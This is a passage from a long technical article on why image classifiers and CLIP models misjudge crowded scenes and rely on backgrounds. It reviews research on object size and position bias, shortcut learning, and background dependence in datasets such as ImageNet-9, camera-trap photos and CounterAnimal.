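The same formula with $n$ equally weighted objects shows why crowded pictures are harder. If the single-object vectors are at right angles, the similarity between the picture and each object is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two objects, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. Each added object therefore makes the picture less similar to every object already there. If one of two objects counts three times as much as the other, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.32, so the weaker object is about as hard to find as one of nine equally weighted objects.

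These figures assume the ideal case, in which all the vectors are at right angles, but some of CLIP's real vectors are not. Kang and colleagues also present the sum as the only possible solution, which seems too strong. Their basic requirement is only that a picture be closer to the captions of objects it contains than to those of other objects, and many other vectors would satisfy that.

CLIP has a marked weakness with real photographs that contain several objects. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to score COCO's 80 categories and got a mean average precision of 36.9%. A ResNet-101 reached 78.5%, but it had the advantage of training on labelled COCO images. A more useful comparison is with the 65.8% that the researchers estimated CLIP should reach if it handled several labels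 normally, based on the accuracy of its first choices. They conclude that CLIP concentrates on the most prominent object and treats the rest as context.

The image's vector still reflects some of the other objects. *GridCLIP* (2023) describes a test on LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand categories. For one version of CLIP, the 100 categories closest to an image's vector included about half of those present in the image. For some other versions, they included less than 20%.

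### Large objects and central objects

Size strongly influences which object dominates. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then compared each scene's vector with those of single-object pictures to find the closest match. With OpenAI's CLIP, the closest match was the large object in 65% of cases, compared with 17%, 9% and 9% for the small ones. For other CLIP-type models, the large object's share ranged from 60% to 87%. The four shares add up to 100% for each model, so they seem to describe how successful matches were divided, not how often the model matched any object in the scene.

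The preference for the largest object was weaker on COCO photographs. That object accounted for 37% to 44% of matches, compared with the 25% expected if all objects were treated equally. Large objects also tend to be the subject of a photograph, so size may not be the only cause.

Abbasi and colleagues trace the preference to the class token. A large object covers more patches, and in their scenes it received more of the class token's attention. Attention weights add up to one, so an added object takes some of the weight that other patches had. If its patches receive as much attention as all the others combined, the share of each of those other patches falls by half. Training captions may also contribute, since the researchers found that they tend to mention larger objects earlier, which could lead the model to learn a vector that emphasises those objects.

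An object's position also affects the answer, which it would not do in a plain average. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose whether each picture contained the object, the furniture, both, or something else. "Both" was always correct, but all 17 models chose it less often when the object was away from the centre. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model chose it 62.9% of the time when the object was on the furniture, and so near the centre, but only 31.9% of the time otherwise. A larger OpenAI model fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and one open-source model from 65.7% to 10.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

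An object under a chair may also be smaller or partly hidden. To rule out these explanations, Chew and colleagues placed single objects of fixed size on textured backgrounds. Accuracy was still lower near the edge, so position itself affects accuracy.

The researchers found that the models' class token attended mainly to the centre of the image, while the vectors of other patches still carried information about objects near the edge. They conclude that the model loses this information when it combines the patches. Drawing red boxes around objects gave this conclusion mixed support. One model improved from 35.1% to 69.0% on off-centre objects, but OpenAI's smaller model fell from 31.9% to 21.8%.

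Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue that the combined vector retains more information than CLIP's answers suggest. They gave CLIP computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, each with one correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They then trained a simple linear classifier to read the colour of a given shape directly from the image vector. In scenes with two objects, it picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time. In a related test, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, so the vector does lose some information in crowded scenes.

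Koishigarina and colleagues left both of CLIP's networks unchanged and learned a single linear transformation of the caption vectors. Accuracy at choosing between captions rose to 95%, which also supports the view that much of the fault lies in the comparison between images and captions.

This makes one of Chew and colleagues' claims less certain. They report that CLIP's image vector loses the concept "dog" when a dog moves from the centre of a picture to the edge. But they test for the concept by rebuilding the image vector from word vectors, so they would also miss a dog encoded in a form that doesn't match the word "dog". Training a classifier to detect off-centre dogs from the image vectors could show whether the information is still there.

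### The second-look hypothesis

John Tsotsos, who co-authored the elephant experiment, thinks these failures all happen because most networks process a picture in a single pass. He told Quanta Magazine that by the last layer "you have everything connected to everything", so any feature anywhere can interfere with any output. The article compares this with a person who glimpses a circle and a square, one red and one blue. When asked for the colour of the square, the person may mix up the two, but will probably notice the confusion and want to look again, and can then attend only to the square.

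According to Tsotsos's theory of selective tuning, after the first pass the strongest signal travels back down through the layers and weakens the features around the object it came from. The next pass then works with features that are less mixed with those of the surroundings.

Several experiments show that isolating an object can help a network recognise it. Rosenfeld and colleagues got the correct label for the partly hidden cat by blacking out everything else, although they supplied the cat's outline themselves. Volokitin and colleagues placed handwritten digits on photographs of places. Their standard network failed to recognise the digits, but one version of the 11-scale design, which processes the middle of the picture in the most detail, succeeded when the digit was close to the centre. In both cases, the network relied on something outside it to select the right place.

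Other methods try to find the region automatically. *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) describes a system that classifies an image, uses class activation maps to choose a region, and then classifies again with a classifier trained for that step. Chen and colleagues avoid choosing a region by running CLIP on many random crops, subtracting a small amount from the crops' scores, and keeping the highest score for each category. A small object fills more of a crop than of the full picture, and some crops leave out the dominant object. But cropping also removes context that might have helped.

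None of these results shows that the lack of a second look caused the errors with the elephant. To take a second look, a network would need to detect that its first answer was unreliable, and if the first pass produced no response at the elephant's position, there would be no signal to send back. It is also unclear whether returning to the pixels would work better than other extra processing, such as step-by-step reasoning in vision-language models. The most direct test would be to add selective tuning to one of the 2018 detectors and run it on the same elephant pictures, but Rosenfeld and colleagues left that for future work.

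## Why training favours cues that later fail

Averaging and wide receptive fields let one part of a picture affect the answer about another. The strength of this effect depends on the weights the network learns in training. Training would reward using grass as evidence for "cow" when the animal is hard to make out, but classifiers also rely on such cues when the object alone would be enough.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

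Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. In their example of stars and moons, most conceivable rules fail even on the training images, such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel, since moons have white pixels too. Some rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts, such as the rule based on location, work on those new images but fail when conditions change. The rule based on shape still works when conditions change, but nothing in the training images favours it over the rule based on location, and only human expectations make it the intended one.

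A model learns a shortcut when its training data contain a misleading cue that predicts the label and the model comes to rely on it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding more data rarely removes such cues, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

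### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels using two numbers, one for the animal's shape ($x_c$, the core feature) and one for the background ($x_s$, the spurious feature). Both average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent Gaussian noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.5 for background, so the background is more reliable.

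If cows and camels are equally common, the best rule adds up the evidence from each feature, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid\text{cow})}{p(x\mid\text{camel})}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

This gives $2x_c$ for shape and $8x_s$ for the background. Only the ratio of the weights affects the label, so the rule simplifies to labelling an image "cow" whenever the score $x_c+4x_s$ is positive. With enough data, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would learn the same ratio.

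For cows, the score has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. The accuracy is the probability that such a score is positive, $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)=\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Camels give the same figure by symmetry. If conditions change, only the mean of the background feature changes:

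| Background feature for cows | Mean score | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean +1, as in training | 5 | $\Phi(2.24)$ = 98.7% | $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1% |
| Mean 0, uninformative | 1 | $\Phi(0.45)$ = 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Mean −1, reversed | −3 | $\Phi(-1.34)$ = 9.0% | 84.1% |

The middle row is for pictures with a neutral background. If cows instead appeared on grass or sand at random, half the pictures would match the training conditions and half would reverse them, so accuracy would be 53.9%.

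A classifier using the background alone would be 97.7% accurate in training conditions, and adding shape improves accuracy by only one percentage point. On an ordinary test, this classifier would score almost the same as one that ignored the animal.

Training worked properly here, since no rule exceeds 98.7% accuracy in training conditions and ignoring the background would lower accuracy by 14.6 points. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose between algorithms, includes this situation in its definition. During training, a spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information.

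That definition leaves out cases in which the core feature is enough to determine the label, because a second feature then adds no information. This is true of many photographs. A clearly visible cow can be identified by its shape on any background, yet classifiers still use the background. Several groups of researchers have tried to explain why.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, blame simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They count a feature as simpler if the decision boundary that makes the best use of it needs fewer straight pieces. For example, a simple rule based on colour can separate white swans from bears, except for polar bears. A rule based on shape could be almost perfect but would need a more complicated boundary.

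One experiment used images made by joining two small pictures. One class had a handwritten zero above a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the vehicles had essentially no effect on the networks' scores, but randomising the digits scrambled them. The networks did not rely on the vehicles, although one of the four designs could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

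Ignoring the vehicles was reasonable, because the digits were the better guide to the class. A second experiment used artificial data in which the simplest feature was less reliable than the others. A single threshold on this feature gave the right class only 95% of the time. Each of the other useful features predicted the class perfectly, but its values alternated between the classes in seven bands. Without the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy. With it, six networks of different sizes scored between 94% and 95%, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help.

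Unlike in the cow and camel example, these networks did worse than they could have even in training conditions. However, the data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations use partly synthetic datasets because researchers lack a general definition of a "feature".

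Cross-entropy loss is part of the explanation. A training image's effect on the logit of its correct class is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that class. An image at 50% therefore has fifty times the effect of one at 99%. Once a simple feature has brought most images close to 99%, those images contribute little to learning anything else.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training favours a shortcut in a small network. Each example consists of many inputs that are either +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. The network's response to the shortcut grows first, and exponentially fast. As the network comes to classify the examples that fit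 the shortcut correctly by a wide margin, learning slows, and its response to the real pattern stays weak. With roughly enough data to learn the real pattern if the shortcut were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

The theorem applies only when the exceptions' share of the data shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if this share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real pattern but retains the shortcut. In that case, the shortcut would only delay learning the real pattern.

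According to the theory in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), computing each update from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours core features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the shortcut dominates even with random batches. But the theorem requires very large batches, which make the updates less random, so the two results may be compatible.

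### Too few exceptions

Models also rely on spurious features that are no simpler than the core feature, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the core feature always gives the right answer, a linear rule can use it, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

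The explanation uses the margin, which is an example's score multiplied by its label when the two classes are labelled +1 and −1. The margin is positive when the answer is correct. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If a linear rule can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent (the usual training method) on cross-entropy gradually approaches this classifier.

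Suppose shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With weights $w_c$ for shape and $w_s$ for the background, cows on grass have a margin of $w_c+w_s$ and cows on sand have a margin of $w_c-w_s$. The smallest weights that make both margins at least 1 are $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$, so the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, however strongly the background correlates with the label.

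In real data from two standard collections of small images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows. They suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases. If so, the many cows on grass will include harder examples than the few cows on sand.

Suppose now that the least cow-like cow on grass has a shape value of only 0.2, while every cow on sand has a value of at least 1. Camels mirror these values. Using shape alone requires a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. But weights of 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for the background also give every example a margin of at least 1, and the overall size of this pair (the square root of the sum of squares) is only 1.8. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background as well as shape. If it is later given a cow on sand with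 a shape value of 0.2, the score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and it labels the cow a camel, although shape alone would have given the right answer. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew.

They also found a statistical skew, which comes from how often each combination of cues occurs. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so each update roughly follows their average. If shape is always right and the background agrees with the label in 90% of images, the background's weight rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 added to the weight for shape. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

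To isolate the statistical skew, the researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They repeated the agreeing copy until its images outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repeating images doesn't create harder cases, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on equal copies. This held for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, although the photograph experiment used only 5,000 different images and overall accuracy was low.

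### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning. They object that simplicity bias describes only what happens early in training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later.

In the main experiment, a linear classifier received 300 numbers per example. One was the core feature, which always equalled the label (+1 or −1). Another was a shortcut, which was ten times as large as the core feature and had the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right. On test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%. Using the core feature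 alone would have given 100% in both cases.

The training loss was close to zero, so training had not stopped too early. Because the shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on it had the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Relying on the shortcut kept the weights small but got about 100 training examples wrong, and the classifier corrected these exceptions by memorising their noise. Squaring one example's 298 noise values and adding the results gives about 298, whereas multiplying them by another example's noise values and adding the products typically gives a sum about 17 above or below zero. Weights built from the exceptions' noise can therefore correct those examples with little effect on the others, but they do not help with new exceptions, whose noise is different. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about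 30% where it did not.

Researchers often attribute such memorising to models having more weights than training examples, but this model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples. To test their explanation, Puli and colleagues kept the data and changed the loss to discourage very large margins, so that all examples would have similar margins. Unlike the shortcut, the core feature gives every example the same margin. With the new loss, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

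This is good evidence that the loss function caused the failure in this artificial task. The improvement was smaller on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Four losses of this type raised accuracy on the model's worst combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs.

Shah and colleagues seem to claim the opposite, but they studied a different case from Puli and colleagues. In their data, a large-margin classifier would combine all the useful features and be more robust, and networks fail because training doesn't find it. That classifier needs a complicated boundary, while Puli and colleagues' main task needs only a linear one, which training approaches. Whether large margins help therefore depends on the features available and on whether training reaches the large-margin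 solution.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

Puli and colleagues made their shortcut ten times as large as the core feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) study this kind of advantage directly. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). A feature may be more available because it is larger, appears in more places, or takes fewer steps to extract.

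Researchers compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because the optimal rule may also use the spurious feature, as in the example of cows and camels. They count only the network's reliance on that feature beyond the optimal classifier's as shortcut bias.

In the main image experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, whose colours both gave evidence about the class. The square was the core feature, and its colour indicated the right class 90% of the time. When the two colours were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network over-relied on it even if its colour was the less reliable guide. The reliability of the colours therefore can't fully explain the network's preference. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects,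 so the same bias could favour them in photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds pictures was more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be, and removing the background's colour or part of its area reduced this excess sensitivity.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide two-layer network mathematically. In their approximation, the network depends more on the feature with the larger value of $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's mean from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu=1.04$. The less reliable feature would therefore have more influence if it were more than about 1.24 times as available as the other.

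The same analysis finds no such bias in linear networks, which appears to contradict Puli and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because Puli and colleagues' data included noise, in the form of 298 irrelevant numbers, and Hermann and colleagues' data did not. Puli and colleagues' classifier could rely on the shortcut because it used those numbers to memorise the exceptions.

### Equal scores, different rules

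If several rules fit the data equally well, the one a network learns may depend on arbitrary details of training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that score about equally well on ordinary test data.

Suppose shape and background both equal the label, +1 or −1, in all the training and test images. One model gives shape a weight of 0.8 and background 0.2, and another does the reverse. Both are 100% accurate. If the background then takes the opposite sign from the label, the score for a cow, labelled +1, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first model and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the second. The second model now misclassifies every image, while the first still makes no errors.

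D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then ran stress tests. Such tests include measuring accuracy on subgroups, using images from a different source, and comparing a model's responses to an input and an altered copy, as the experiments with pasted objects do. In all four fields, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests.

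Differences in how models from separate training runs fail suggest that the data did not determine which shortcut each model used. If the data had forced every good model to use the same shortcut, they should all fail in roughly the same way. A stress test of one trained model may therefore be a poor guide to how another will behave, even if the two have the same design and the same ordinary accuracy.

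### Whether the data or the learner is at fault

Some failures are hard to attribute to the learning algorithm. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that were not visible in the photographs, so the marks could add information. The best possible model on those data would have to use the marks, and would fail when used on patients no doctor had examined yet.

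*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that a typical task definition doesn't specify how to solve the task. The model isn't required to classify an animal by its body, and if the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut, the shortcut can be the better predictor in the data provided. On this view, someone who wants a model to ignore the background has to build that requirement into the training images or the loss.

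Using the background can also be worthwhile when conditions sometimes change. In the cow and camel example, the rule that uses both features is more accurate than shape alone as long as the background reverses in fewer than about 16% of pictures. That rule could be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a car that must recognise a cow on a motorway, because there the unusual cases matter most.

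But several of the experiments do suggest that the way models learn is a cause. Shah and colleagues' networks scored 95% when 100% was possible, so they fell short even by the standard they were trained on. Puli and colleagues' classifier had a perfect core feature available, and changing the loss, with the same data, made it use that feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can reduce performance on some groups of examples even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

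The two explanations also differ in how a remedy would affect ordinary accuracy. If the spurious feature adds real information, giving it up lowers ordinary accuracy, by 14.6 points in the Gaussian example. If the core feature is sufficient, a model can stop using the spurious one without this loss, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this is often possible. Photographs probably include both cases. A large, clear cow is recognisable without its background, but a distant animal that covers a few blurred pixels may not be.

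For most photographs, nobody knows how accurate the best rule based on the object alone would be. A drop in accuracy on a new background therefore can't show whether a model relies on the background more than its training data justified.

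## Reliance on backgrounds and companion objects

To measure how much a classifier depends on the background, experimenters need pictures in which the object stays the same and the background changes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made such pictures from ImageNet in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to form ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. A program traced each object's outline, and the researchers removed badly traced objects from the test set by hand.

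They then used the separated objects and backgrounds to build several versions of the test set. One places each object on a background from another image of the same class, a second uses a background from a random class, and a third always uses a background from the next class on the list. Other versions keep only the background and fill the object's place with black or with a repeated strip of the surroundings.

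### What backgrounds contribute

Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the original test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the hole left by the removed object, since the hole's size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black had never seen a real background, but it still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

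The 40% to 50% figure shows how much information backgrounds contain, but a network that trains on complete pictures might ignore that information. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave background-only images to ten networks that had trained on complete pictures. The five that had learned only the nine broad classes scored 42% to 46%, and the five that had trained on all of ImageNet scored 12% to 21%.

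A more direct measure is the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds. It ranged from 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 for the other five. The researchers could not explain why the gap was smaller for the ImageNet-trained networks. Training on more finely divided classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes did not noticeably reduce it.

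The same-class version provides a control that the experiments with pasted elephants lacked. Its pictures have the same cut edges and mismatched lighting as those with random backgrounds, so these flaws can't explain the difference in accuracy between the two, though they may lower accuracy a great deal on both. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered its accuracy by 13.9 points, and changing the class of the background lowered it by only 6.0 more. The 13.9-point drop probably includes some dependence on background too, because a same-class background can still be wrong for the object, such as a forest behind a penguin.

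More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. The ImageNet-trained network with the lowest ordinary accuracy (67.9%) had a gap of 13.6 points, while the one with the highest (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8 points. The more accurate networks were also somewhat better at classifying backgrounds alone. They had evidently learned more about both objects and backgrounds, and were less easily misled when the two did not match.

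### The worst background for each object

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier return the background's class instead of the object's. On random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the study's nine classes still labelled 75.6% of the objects correctly.

The two results are compatible because a search through many backgrounds will find rare failures. Suppose each background misled the classifier about only one object in a thousand, independently of the others. A search through 2,000 backgrounds would find a misleading one for about 86% of objects. In reality, some backgrounds were far more effective than others. The worst insect background made the ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure matters most where someone can choose the background to cause an error, and it greatly overstates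 how often an ordinary change of scene will cause one.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network trained on the original pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of them. They counted the pictures that the network classified correctly in the original version but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. Some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting, because accuracy fell by 12.2 points even when the new backgrounds came from the right class, compared with 32.4 points when they were random.

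### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds in the training images carry no information about the class, a network has no reason to learn them. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on different versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each on the others. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Trained on | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
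| Original photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |

Training on cut-out objects placed on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures from 53.6% to 71.5% and almost removed the network's ability to classify backgrounds alone. Training on cut-outs with same-class backgrounds gave no improvement, so the gain did not come simply from the network getting used to cut-outs. Training on random backgrounds also lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%.

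Of the 12.7 points lost, 10.9 seem to come from training on cut-outs and only 1.8 from making the backgrounds random. The network in the middle row, which trained on cut-outs with informative backgrounds, also did badly on the original photographs, at 75.0%. This suggests that the full loss does not measure the value of the information in backgrounds. On cut-outs with same-class backgrounds, where the background is still helpful, the network that had learned to ignore it did 3.1 points worse than the one that had learned to use it.

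This roughly shows what a classifier would lose by relying on the object alone, at least for nine broad classes and objects large enough to cut out. The loss is much closer to what we would expect if the object were sufficient than to the 14.6 points lost in the Gaussian example of cows and camels. It could be different for small or blurred objects.

### Animals at new camera locations

Cut-outs can't show how much backgrounds matter in unedited photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) open *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with three photographs of cows they gave to a commercial recognition service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another seaside picture its closest label was "mammal".

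For a systematic test they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures automatically when they sense heat or movement. The background at each location hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from 10 locations and tested it on other days at those locations and on 9 new ones. (They used the remaining location to tune the training.) The table shows how many pictures it got wrong:

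| What the classifier received | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations, although the region and the species were the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the images removes most of the background, and it roughly halved both the error rate and the number of points lost at new locations. But the error rate on cropped images still more than doubled, so the background that cropping removes can't be the whole cause. A crop keeps some ground around the animal, along with the lighting, flash type and camera angle. The classifier may also have learned the poses and distances that were common at particular cameras.

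Adding more training pictures from the same places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Finding an animal against a new background seems to be easier than naming it. Detectors that only had to find the animals lost much less at new locations, with mean average precision falling from about 77 to about 71. This drop almost disappeared when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection from each burst of pictures.

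A new region may have new species as well as new backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses for both reasons. They propose finding animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region.

### CounterAnimal

CLIP learned from web pictures with far more varied backgrounds, so it might depend less on the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, using a dataset called CounterAnimal. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and removed unclear ones. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran a CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.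 For each animal, photographs with the background on which CLIP did best formed the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst formed the "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0% with similar changes of background.

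That drop is partly due to selection, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups on which this model's performance differed most. But the other CLIP models also lost between 9 and 24 points, so the hard photographs are harder for CLIP in general.

Networks trained on ImageNet lost between 8 and 20 points, so Wang and colleagues concluded that such networks are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. In one comparison of models with almost the same accuracy on the easy group, an ImageNet-trained Vision Transformer fell from 85.0% to 75.0%, and a CLIP model of the same design fell from 85.0% to 70.6%. But the researchers used a CLIP model to choose the photographs in the hard group, which favours the ImageNet-trained networks. The ranking might have been reversed if they had used an ImageNet-trained network instead.

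Other tests give conflicting rankings. *From What to How* (2025) describes CLIP as more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) tested 42 models by adding noise to parts of ImageNet photographs and found that CLIP's Vision Transformers were highly sensitive to features outside the object.

The evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds at all is stronger. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's results on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on backgrounds of water or land, which was made without using CLIP. OpenAI's model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

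### Objections to CounterAnimal

The easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal show different individual animals, so they can differ in more than the background. For example, a flamingo in the "sky" group is likely to be flying, while one in the "water" group is likely to be standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out how many of the errors come from the background.

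One method divides an image into groups of similar patches. It then stops CLIP's class token from attending to one group at a time and records how far the similarity between the image and the predicted caption falls. A large fall means the group was important to the answer. If the important patches behind a wrong answer lie mostly outside the animal, the method attributes the error to the background.

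The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. The paper doesn't state that these percentages are shares of errors, but its other figures only make sense if they are. Background errors would then affect 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, and this difference would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups' error rates. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

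I would not take this as proof that backgrounds cause only a tenth of the gap.

The method uses only the evidence for the wrong answer, so it can miss errors caused by the absence of a familiar background. Suppose snow normally raises CLIP's score for "polar bear". When a polar bear stands on grass, its shape might match "brown bear" slightly better. The patches supporting "brown bear" would lie on the animal, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even if CLIP would have named the same bear correctly on snow.

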